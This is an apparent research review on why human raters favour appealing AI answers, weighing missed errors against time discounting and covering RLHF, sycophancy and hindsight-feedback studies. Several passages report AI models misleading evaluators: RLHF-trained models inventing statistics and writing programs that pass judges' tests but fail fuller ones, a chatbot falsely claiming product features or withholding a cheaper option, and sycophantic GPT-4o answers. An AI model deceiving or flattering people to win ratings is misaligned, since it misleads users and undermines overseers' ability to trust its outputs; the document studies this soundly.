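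Zhou and colleagues found that raters slightly disfavour hedged answers, perhaps partly because raters notice mistakes in a hesitant answer that they would overlook in a firm one. Tone may affect the truthfulness ratings in datasets such as MultiPref in the same way.

### Planted mistakes

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers that a language model had written with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

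A rater can sensibly prefer a long answer with one wrong date to a single correct sentence. Preferring a false answer to a true one with bad grammar is harder to defend, unless the falsehood is trivial.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate ratings on several dimensions, including accuracy, instead of one overall judgment. This significantly improved the language models' evaluations, particularly on factual accuracy, but not the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers who had noticed the errors but given them little weight should have rated those answers lower on accuracy, so the result suggests that many had not noticed them.

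For their experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions, about half from the question set TruthfulQA and a podcast that debunks health fads, and the rest from GPT-4. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One answer was designed to agree persuasively, while the other corrected the user and explained why the belief was wrong.

The researchers deliberately made the comparison hard. For each misconception, they generated 4,096 answers that agreed with it and used a reward model to pick the best one. Five crowdworkers then judged each pair without internet access. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each one being true.

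Judges tended to choose answers that corrected a misconception over answers that agreed with it, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. This pattern fits judges who wanted the true answer but sometimes couldn't tell which one it was. They were not the users who held the false beliefs, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement, and a general liking for agreeable answers would have affected easy and hard misconceptions alike.

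Arena voters may hold the misconception too, but they can look things up, and few of the answers they see are the most persuasive of four thousand attempts. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time, but the researchers showed people only corrections that came with an explanation.

### Judges paid to be right

Crowdworkers may miss errors because they have no reason to look hard. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid their judges more for correct decisions and compared those decisions with gold labels, answers established independently and more carefully.

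In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers each had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. Groups of three to five people without a time limit had already established the right answers.

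In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The gold label came from each problem's full set of tests, 34 on average.

For each task, the judges evaluated the same model's outputs on 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

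| Task and source of reward | Judges' decisions that were wrong | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, arena votes | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. Judges approved the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the first reading experiment, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

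The evaluators put at least as much effort into the later versions. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take perhaps a quarter of an hour to read. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so the results don't show how many of these mistakes the evaluators would have avoided with more time.

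According to the judges' comments, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence before training. Afterwards they were more consistent and included convincing but invented statistics and quotations. Faulty programs had typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but after training some passed every test the judge tried. One of these passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while the version from before training, whose faults were easier to catch, passed 58.3 per cent.

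### The bugs in the training

The rise in human error has become well-known evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may account for much of the result.

In the reading task, the reward models scored each argument without access to the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The language model in training received only the first 482 tokens of each passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, nearly 90% of the questions couldn't be answered from that much text. On those questions, the model could raise its reward only by arguing more convincingly for a guess.

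Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the reward model based on arena votes. They gave both models the whole passage, which required replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to more than 70 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original setup.

When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance but, unlike in the original, did not fall as the reward rose. The choice of model or the wording of the prompts must therefore have mattered as well as the missing text.

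They did not rerun the programming experiment, in which the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit might favour dense programs that people find hard to read, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that they never rewarded deception as such. That is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since real raters often vote without checking. But it doesn't justify withholding most of the passage from the model that had to answer the question, because no company would choose to train an assistant that way.

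The bugs affected how the misleading answers were produced, but not how people judged them. The judges had the passage and a financial incentive to be right, yet they approved more of the wrong answers when the arguments became more convincing. The claim that ordinary RLHF produces such answers in the reading task no longer has good support. Nobody has yet repeated the human judging with models from the corrected training, so the size of the problem in normal practice is unknown.

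### Missed or accepted?

Asking people directly about correctness is the clearest way to tell whether they missed an error or knowingly accepted it, and both Hosking's and Wen's teams did this. Their judges had no reason to hide an error they had seen, and Wen's judges lost money if they approved one. Both teams' results suggest that people missed the errors, as does the drop in Sharma and colleagues' experiment when the misconceptions were harder.

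The evidence that people knowingly accept errors is much weaker. In an earlier experiment by Hosking and colleagues, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 answers while another group rated the overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. People may well care more about getting an answer than about whether every fact in it is right, but the group rating quality may also not have noticed the errors. Raters may likewise have missed the errors in Wu and Aji's study, which found that false answers beat short ones.

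The crowdworkers who marked errors also rated each answer's quality, and those ratings followed the errors more closely. Hosking and colleagues take this as a sign that looking for errors first makes people count them more heavily, though some of the closer match would arise because the same person made both judgments. Because each crowdworker judged two answers at a time, researchers could test acceptance directly by counting how often someone marked only one answer as factually wrong and still rated it higher.

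## Why a taste for appealing answers is not yet a discount rate

The experiments suggest that most raters who approved wrong answers had missed the errors, but some raters may see a fault and discount it because it won't matter for months. To measure how much of the preference for appealing answers comes from discounting, researchers would have to separate discounting from everything else that makes a later loss count for less.

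### Three discount functions

A discount function, D(t), is the weight someone gives to a cost or benefit after a delay of *t*, compared with the same cost or benefit today. The shop owner who treats ten hours of repair work in three months as just as bad as nine hours today has a D of 0.9 at three months.

Exponential discounting removes the same proportion of the weight in every period:

D(t) = δ^t

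If δ is 0.9 per quarter, the weight is 0.9 after three months, 0.81 after six and 0.66 after a year.

Hyperbolic discounting is steep at first and flattens out later:

D(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting combines a single drop for anything that isn't immediate with a constant rate after that:

D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδ^t for every later date

A β below 1 means present bias. The table shows how many hours of work today would seem as bad as ten hours of repair work later. Time is in quarters, and the constants make all three functions give about nine hours at a delay of three months.

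| Repair work due in | Exponential (δ = 0.9) | Hyperbolic (k = 0.111) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.92, δ = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9.0 hours | 9.0 hours | 9.0 hours |
| 1 year | 6.6 hours | 6.9 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 2 years | 4.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 7.8 hours |
| 5 years | 1.2 hours | 3.1 hours | 6.1 hours |

How someone weighs a loss three months away doesn't show which discount function they follow, although the weights these functions give a loss five years away differ by a factor of five.

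Economists became interested in the second and third functions partly because people change their minds as a date approaches. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard example. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but a month later some of them take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. An exponential discounter would never switch, because each extra day of delay reduces a payment's value by the same proportion. Someone with a β of 0.85 could switch, because β reduces both payments by the same proportion while they are in the future, but once the $100 is available immediately, β reduces only the $110, to about $93.50.

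### The rater's comparison

In the online shop example, the polished script A overwrites old orders after three months, and the plain script B keeps working. A rater who compares them can be thought of as working out

immediate advantage of A − w × q × D(t) × later loss

where *w* is how much the rater cares about whoever bears the loss, from 0 for not at all to 1 for as much as about themselves. The chance of the loss, as the rater perceives it, is *q*. A rater who has no idea that the script could fail has a *q* of 0.

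Suppose that A's immediate advantage is worth 1 and the later loss is worth 4, in the same units. A patient shop owner who knew about the fault would value A at 1 − 4 = −3 relative to B, and so choose B. If raters split evenly between the scripts, then 1 = 4 × w × q × D, so w × q × D must be 0.25. Raters with very different values of w, q and D could all give that product.

| Rater | w | q | D at three months | Product |
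|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows and cares, but discounts steeply | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cares and is patient, but thinks the fault unlikely | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Knows and is patient, but cares little about the owner | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A moderate amount of all three | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

Of the first three raters, only the one who thought the fault unlikely has an immediate-appeal bias, and a warning about the fault would change that rater's vote. The steep discounter and the indifferent rater would vote the same way even if they knew the results in full. In the indifferent rater's case, a developer would have to ask the shop's owner instead to get a different answer. If the owner really does discount as steeply as the steep discounter, it isn't clear that the developer should correct the vote.

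The discounting explanation requires extreme impatience in this example. A D of 0.25 at three months means counting ten hours of repair work three months away as two and a half. If the discounting were exponential, a loss a year away would get less than half a per cent of its full weight. Discounting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole split, but the advantage of 1 and the loss of 4 are invented, and nobody knows the real values for arena votes.

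### Why more votes don't help

Assume that the votes follow the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(1 − 4wqD))

If 50 out of 100 raters choose A, the product w × q × D is probably somewhere between 0.15 and 0.35. If 500,000 out of a million choose it, the product is between 0.249 and 0.251. The extra votes make the estimate much more precise, but all four raters in the table still fit it perfectly. Even unlimited votes of this kind could not tell the four apart, which is called a failure of identification.

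The product may not describe any actual rater either. Suppose half the votes come from fresh raters who think the fault has a 40 per cent chance of causing the loss, and half from tired raters who put it at 10 per cent. All of them are patient and care about the owner. About 35 per cent of the fresh raters and 65 per cent of the tired ones choose A, so the votes split evenly. The product estimated from the data would be 0.25, which is wrong for both groups.

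Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that the condition of raters could distort preference data in this way. Collecting more votes averages out the effects of strain if they are random, but not if many raters work under the same pressure and it pushes their choices in the same direction. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, not evidence that this has happened. It notes that the available datasets rarely record workload, breaks or time on task, so a researcher usually couldn't tell which votes came from tired raters.

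### Noise in the votes

People also vote partly at random, because they misread an answer or click in a hurry. A number *c* can represent how closely the votes follow the comparison:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−c(1 − 4wqD))

When *c* is near 0, raters choose almost at random. When *c* is large, nearly all of them choose the script that comes out ahead. An even split gives the same product for any *c*, but for any other split the product depends on *c*. If 60 per cent of raters choose A, for example, the product is 0.05 when *c* is 0.5, 0.15 when it is 1, and 0.20 when it is 2.

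Researchers can avoid this problem by using many comparisons in which the immediate advantage and the later loss vary. A regression then gives one coefficient for the immediate advantage, which equals *c*, and one for the later loss, which equals *c* × w × q × D. Suppose careful voters have coefficients of 1.0 and 0.25, and hurried voters have 0.4 and 0.10. The hurried voters respond 40% as strongly to both the advantage and the loss, so the ratio of the second coefficient to the first is 0.25 for both groups. Their smaller coefficient for the later loss therefore reflects noisier votes rather than different priorities.

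Only the ratio of the coefficients is therefore meaningful, and it equals w × q × D. Taking the ratio removes the noise but does not separate the three explanations.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The rater's *q* depends on what the rater can see. Researchers call it partial observability when some of what matters is hidden from the person judging. Suppose two versions of script A look identical on the screen but rely on different releases of a hidden component, and one fails on day 92 while the other never fails. Raters would vote for both equally often, no matter how patient they were or how much they cared about the shop, because their votes can reflect only how often they expect such a script to fail.

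That expectation may be accurate. If one polished script in four does fail in this way, a patient and caring rater who knows nothing more should have a *q* of 0.25, and an even split is the correct response to the available information. A researcher who later looks only at the scripts that failed would see many votes for bad answers and could easily conclude that the raters were short-sighted.

Partial observability also affects training. A language model can lower the rater's *q* by writing scripts with fewer faults or scripts whose faults are harder to see, and both get more votes. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, some programs passed every test a judge tried but failed much of the full test set, which shows what training could produce when faults become harder to see.

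### Varying the delay

One way to separate three quantities that are multiplied together is to change one and hold the other two constant. Suppose that raters compare scripts with the same fault, which takes effect after one month in some scripts and after thirteen months in others, and that the product is 0.25 at one month and 0.20 at thirteen. If *w*, *q* and the size of the loss are the same at both delays, they cancel when we divide one product by the other, and D has fallen by a fifth over the extra year.

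The 20 per cent figure depends on that assumption, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The owner may have replaced the script within thirteen months, so raters may think the fault is less likely to matter. The owner may also have sold the shop, and raters may care less about the buyer. The loss may also be larger by then, because there are more orders to overwrite. If raters think the later fault is a tenth less likely to cause harm, D has fallen by 11 per cent instead of 20.

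Even if the assumption holds, varying the delay does not reveal present bias. In the quasi-hyperbolic function, the product is w × q × β × δ^t for every future loss, so comparing one month with thirteen cancels β along with *w* and *q* and gives only δ. To estimate β, researchers would need choices in which the advantage also arrives later. A vote between two answers on a screen is not such a choice, because much of the appeal is immediate.

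### Patient people who seem impatient

The assumption that *q* stays constant also fails if people find distant events harder to foresee. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) shows that this difficulty alone can make perfectly patient people behave as if they discounted the future.

In their model, a person forms a rough impression of how good or bad a future event will be. The impression is right on average but contains noise, and the noise grows with the delay. A sensible person allows for this by moving their estimate towards what is usual for events of that kind:

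estimate = usual value + D(t) × (impression − usual value)

If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, then D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α is the noise variance added in each period divided by the natural variance among such events. This is the hyperbolic discount function, even though the people in the model care about the future as much as the present.

Gabaix and Laibson describe a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Hitting it would do 4 units of harm, while steering around it now would do 2. Most potholes do about 1 unit of harm, and the noise in the driver's view at that distance has nine times the variance of harm across potholes. D is therefore 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and the average driver estimates the harm as 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3. That is less than 2, so the driver carries on and hits the pothole. The driver would have steered around it with a better view,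 but an observer who knew its real size might think the driver didn't care about the future.

The same arithmetic applies to the shop. If most scripts cause no later loss, and the noise at three months has three times the variance of losses in general, D is 0.25. A patient rater who cares fully about the owner would then, on average, judge the loss of 4 to be a loss of 1, which equals the immediate advantage.

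Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who fits a standard statistical model to these people's choices, wrongly assuming that they know the payoffs and discount them, will recover 1/(1 + αt) as the discount function. The model fits perfectly, so the researcher cannot detect the mistake from the choices alone.

The resemblance depends on the usual value being close to zero. If people expect most scripts to cause a loss of 1, a loss of 0.5 will seem larger to them the further away it is, which is the opposite of discounting.

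Unlike true impatience, Gabaix and Laibson's explanation predicts that people will seem more patient when they have experience of the subject or more time to think, and that the apparent discounting will disappear if they are fully informed. They cite an experiment in which people chose more patiently when they had an extra hour to consider how to divide a task between now and later. They also cite research on monkeys, which behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10 per cent a second in an abstract computer task but showed very little discounting in a task that resembled foraging. Neither finding proves that limited foresight fully explains the behaviour, and Gabaix and Laibson accept that true discounting also exists. But their model predicts a lot of apparent impatience in people like arena voters, who spend little time on unfamiliar material.

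### Hyperbolic choices without any delay

Raters who were told exactly what would go wrong and when would not have to foresee it, but they would still have to work out how much the loss matters. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tested whether the difficulty of such calculations could by itself produce choices that look like hyperbolic discounting.

In one experiment, 500 people valued delayed payments, such as $50 in twelve months. They also valued immediate payments that had been reduced repeatedly, such as $50 reduced by 4 per cent twelve times. The second task involves no waiting and has a correct answer, which is about $30.60 in this example. People who answer it like hyperbolic discounters are therefore making a mistake that loses them money.

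People made that mistake consistently, undervaluing payments that had shrunk a few times and overvaluing payments that had shrunk many times. Their apparent annual discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year when the delays were real, and by 4.8 points, or 86 per cent as much, with the shrinking payments. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic function to the shrinking payments, they recovered the correct 4 per cent reduction per step but also got a β of 0.85. Researchers would normally take that β as strong evidence of present bias, but the shrinking payments involved no delay.

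The mistakes also predicted how people valued real delays, with a correlation of 0.34 between the two kinds of question. In a separate experiment, the hyperbolic pattern was a tenth as strong in decisions where people were certain of their answer and repeated it when asked again. The pattern was stronger when people had to do arithmetic to work out the amounts or dates within a time limit.

The long delays in these experiments were hypothetical, because the researchers couldn't easily pay people seven years later. But the link between uncertainty and hyperbolic choices also appeared when people chose between real food-delivery vouchers usable within a year.

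Enke and colleagues still found some present bias in a better test. They moved both payments four to six months into the future, keeping the gap between them the same so that the calculation was no harder. People became slightly more patient, by about 4 percentage points a year, as present bias would predict. With shrinking payments the change went in the opposite direction, so mistakes in calculation can't explain the increase in patience. The effect was much smaller than the β estimated from the shape of the discount function would suggest.

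Weighing script A's polish against a loss of data in three months is harder for a rater than valuing $50, because neither the polish nor the loss has a dollar value. A hyperbolic curve in raters' votes at several delays would therefore be weak evidence of present bias, even if the raters knew about every fault.

### Air conditioners and inattention

Economists have faced the same difficulty with ordinary purchases for decades. Hausman (1979), in *Individual discount rates and the purchase and utilization of energy-using durables*, estimated a discount rate from 65 purchases of room air conditioners in the United States. An efficient model costs more to buy but uses less electricity, so a buyer who chooses a cheap, inefficient one accepts higher bills later.

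Hausman estimated how much the purchase price and the annual running cost affected which model people chose. As with votes, only the ratio of the two coefficients was meaningful. That ratio implied that buyers would pay an extra dollar for an air conditioner only if it saved them about 23 cents a year in running costs. Over an average life of almost ten years, this corresponds to a discount rate of 26.4 per cent a year. The rate fell to 14.8 per cent when Hausman allowed for the possibility that efficient models last longer.

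The estimated discount rate fell as income rose, from 39 per cent for households on about $10,000 a year to 8.9 per cent for those on about $35,000. The rate was 89 per cent for the poorest group and 5.1 per cent for the richest, but the poorest group had only six households and the richest only three. Gately (1980) did similar calculations for refrigerators and found rates between 45 and 300 per cent.

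A discount rate of 26 per cent seems implausibly high, and much of the later dispute has been about whether buyers were impatient or inattentive to running costs. Hausman assumed that households would notice how much electricity their air conditioners used and make informed choices. If buyers took only three-quarters of the running cost into account, Hausman's ratio would correspond to a discount rate of about 15 per cent. If they took half of it into account, the rate would be about 3 per cent, lower than many interest rates.

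It was much easier to estimate a discount rate in this setting than it is in an arena. The buyers paid both the price and the bills, so *w* was close to 1, and Hausman had measurements of both costs in dollars. But he had no measurement of how much of the running cost buyers noticed, and that gap alone meant the discount rate could be almost anywhere between 3 and 26 per cent. Votes on AI answers don't provide that quantity or most of the others.

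A more direct approach is to measure people's discounting separately. NBER's *Individual Discount Rates and Energy-Efficient Purchasing* describes a survey in which Richard Newell and Juha Siikamäki asked 1,200 American homeowners to choose between $1,000 today and a larger sum in a year, then related their answers to their decisions about energy efficiency. This avoids inferring impatience from purchases that people may have made without paying attention. But Enke and colleagues found that people make systematic mistakes when they answer this kind of question about future sums of money.

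### What choices can identify

The problem with Hausman's estimate is an instance of a general result. Economists often study choices that affect a person's later options, such as whether to stay in education or when to retire. To explain these choices, they need to know what each option is worth to the person now and how much the person discounts the future (the discount factor). According to Abbring and Daljord (2020), John Rust in 1994 and then Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that choices don't identify the discount factor without further restrictions.

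In the shop example, the loss of 4 was an assumption, because researchers can't observe how bad the later loss seems to a rater. Even if *w* and *q* are both known to be 1, an even split requires only that D multiplied by the loss equals 1. A patient rater with a D of 1 who puts the loss at 1 would vote the same way as a rater with a D of 0.25 who puts it at 4. Whatever discount factor a researcher proposes, some size of loss fits the votes equally well. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) note that, for most of the successful results in this field, researchers used to avoid the problem by assuming that they knew the discount factor and everything else except the payoffs.

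It can help researchers estimate a discount factor if they can assume that some variable affects later outcomes but not what an option is worth today. The date on which a fault takes effect is an example, which is why varying the delay is promising. However, Abbring and Daljord show that in models with repeated choices, several discount factors can fit the same choices even under this assumption, contrary to what many economists had believed. The assumption does have testable implications, so researchers can sometimes find out that it is wrong.

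Shah and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem in AI research. Without assumptions about how people's planning is biased, even infinite data on their behaviour isn't enough to work out what they want, because some pattern of biased planning could produce that behaviour from any goal. They imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. But a computer that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and could delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

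Correcting preference data for short-sightedness too quickly is risky. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists myopia among the human biases that could affect raters, and suggests that developers could correct for bias by working backwards through a model of human behaviour. That could work if the model is right. But a developer who mistook raters' failure to notice a fault for steep discounting would give more weight to all distant consequences, when the raters only needed to know about the fault.

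### Borrowing a discount rate

No published study appears to have estimated a discount rate from people's choices between AI answers. The closest work concerns different choices or different subjects. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) discusses how people who compare short stretches of an AI system's behaviour might discount rewards that come later in each stretch. The paper describes a rater's discount factor as unobservable, and offers its advice on the subject as speculation because the field lacked a rigorous treatment. Its problem is easier in one respect, because the rewards fall within the behaviour that the rater judges, whereas Script A overwrites its first order long after the vote.

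*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports discount rates for two Qwen3 language models, based on their answers to a standard questionnaire about smaller payments now and larger ones later. The models' answers were far more patient than people's. Their *k*, the constant in the hyperbolic function, was about 0.002, compared with 0.013 for the healthy participants in an earlier human study. A model's answers about money are not evidence of how patient its raters were, because it may have learned them from any part of its training.

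Without an estimate from AI preference data, researchers could do what Abbring and Daljord say economists usually do and fix the discount factor at a plausible value. That choice would largely determine the result. Hausman's rate of 26.4 per cent a year gives a D of 0.94 for the ninety-two days before script A fails, while the human figure from the questionnaire, where time is in days, gives 0.46. If votes split evenly, Hausman's rate puts w × q at 0.27, which means that discounting hardly matters and raters must have overlooked or dismissed most of the loss. The questionnaire figure puts w × q at 0.55, which means that impatience accounts for about as much of the result as ignorance and indifference together.

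## Judgments made after the consequences are known

Researchers can ask people to judge an answer again once they know how it turned out. This second judgment comes closer than any other existing evidence to measuring immediate-appeal bias. A correctness label can show that script A fails, but a shop owner who rates the script again after losing orders also shows how much the failure matters compared with everything the owner liked about it.

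### Shopping advice, rated twice

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, collected ratings before and after people learned whether a chatbot had advised them well. They built three tasks in which a chatbot helps a customer choose a restaurant, an online course or a product from an online shop. The customer can pick one of three options or none. Each option has a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. Only the chatbot can see the list of features, some of which are left unspecified, so the customer has to ask it which options meet a particular requirement.

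A formula called true utility scores the customer's decision. Choosing nothing scores 0, and choosing an option that fails the requirement scores −1. Choosing an option that meets the requirement scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $950 for a dishwasher when the cheapest suitable one costs $770 scores 0.81.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and gave the feedback for training. It read conversations with two shops' chatbots and picked the shop with the better service. For immediate feedback, it picked straight after the conversations. For hindsight feedback, it first decided what to buy, and a simulation revealed whether the purchase met the requirement. "Partial" hindsight gave the customer limited information about the outcome, while "oracle" hindsight gave all of it. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons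 for each task.

The researchers simulated the outcomes because letting real people suffer the results of bad advice would be expensive and ethically difficult. The simulation could be useful without being very accurate because it didn't depend on what the chatbot said. A chatbot that exaggerates can make a customer expect too much of a television, but the exaggeration doesn't change the simulated outcome.

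In the shopping task, a small chatbot (Llama-2-7B) trained on immediate feedback earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its average true utility was −0.71, so at least 71 per cent of its simulated customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. When the same chatbot was trained on partial hindsight, its true utility was 0.18, or 0.12 when the weaker Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes. Training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in the restaurant and course tasks.

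No humans took part in these simulations. To check the simulated customer, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the language model agreed with the majority in all ten. That is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority in only 90 per cent of scenarios would still have about a one-in-three chance of matching it in all ten.

### The ratings people gave

The human study covered only the shopping task. Two hundred people each used one of two versions of a newer chatbot, Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. They received a requirement, asked about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They all rated the service from 1 to 5, then rated it again after buyers learned whether their item met the requirement. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

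| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings differed by 0.05, which is well within what chance would produce with about 100 people in each group, even though one chatbot led to much worse purchases. An arena that collected only these ratings would have shown no clear difference between the two. The first rating had a detectable correlation with true utility only among people who used the chatbot that led to better purchases.

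The second ratings are also limited because participants who bought nothing received no new information. If the chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a suitable television, they never found out. Each participant also used only one chatbot, so none could compare its advice with the other's.

Training on partial hindsight has a similar gap. In one simulated conversation, a chatbot trained this way recommended the $950 dishwasher from the earlier calculation and didn't mention the suitable $770 one. The customer got the feature they asked for, so learning about the purchase alone would not have exposed the bad advice. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, which can still reward a chatbot for withholding information about options the customer doesn't buy.

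### Why the drop in ratings doesn't measure discounting

The average rating of the worse chatbot fell by 1.09 points once people knew the outcome. Participants had rated it highly because they believed its claims, and some lowered their rating when they learned that the claims were false. The drop does not measure how heavily people discount the future. The study took about five minutes and the purchases were imaginary, so participants had no real delay to discount.

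A study with a real delay would be harder to interpret, because waiting changes two things at once. When the shop owner rates script A again after three months, the owner knows about the fault, and the loss is no longer in the future. In the model of w, q and D, the steep discounter and the patient rater who thought the fault unlikely would lower their ratings of script A by the same amount, so a researcher could not distinguish them by that change.

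A second rating can still help to identify raters who knew about the fault but didn't much care about the owner. They would have no reason to change their minds after three months, since the loss still falls on someone else. Researchers could therefore use second ratings to separate indifference from the other two explanations, provided they asked the original raters and not only the people who bore the loss.

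The second rating may also come too early. Liang and colleagues define the value of an outcome as a discounted sum of everything that follows:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here *r* is the benefit or harm in each period and γ is a discount factor, which they assume rather than estimate. A judgment that covers only the first *n* periods misses the rest of the sum. They prove that the missing part is at most a share γⁿ of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. If γ is 0.5 per quarter, a judgment that covers five quarters misses at most about 3 per cent. If γ is 0.9, it could miss 59 per cent. How long researchers need to wait therefore depends on how patient people are, which preference data has not revealed.

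### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, ratings given at the time of use favoured a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI soon withdrew. The evidence is OpenAI's own account of this one incident, in two short posts that include almost no figures and do not analyse a dataset.

The update reached ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. It believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that the user feedback had probably made the problem worse by favouring agreeable answers.

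The tests before launch looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users had responded well. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the problem, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

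In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It said it was revising how it collected and used feedback, to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In the second post, it said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let some users volunteer to try new models early.

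OpenAI's account fits immediate-appeal bias, but the "short-term feedback" could have come from users who didn't realise the model was flattering them, or from users who noticed and enjoyed it. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the role of the thumbs-up data is uncertain. The posts don't report any users rating the same answer a second time. The thumbs data leaves out everyone who didn't click, and a thumbs-up on a flattering answer doesn't show how the user would have rated a franker one.

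Asking users about their satisfaction later would help only if they had learned more in the meantime about whether the advice was good. Someone who resigned on a chatbot's bad advice might know within a month that it was a mistake. But if the chatbot had assured them that a quarrel was entirely their sister's fault, they might still be satisfied with that answer a year later, even though they were still not speaking to her.

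### Advice after a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about conflicts of this kind. Their three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, went beyond *ELEPHANT*'s comparison of preferred and rejected answers by asking people what they intended to do after reading the advice.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the person to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of the person's behaviour. In the third experiment, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the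 user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after affirming advice than after disapproving advice. The trust scale ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Measure | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Real conflict |
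|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the advice's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

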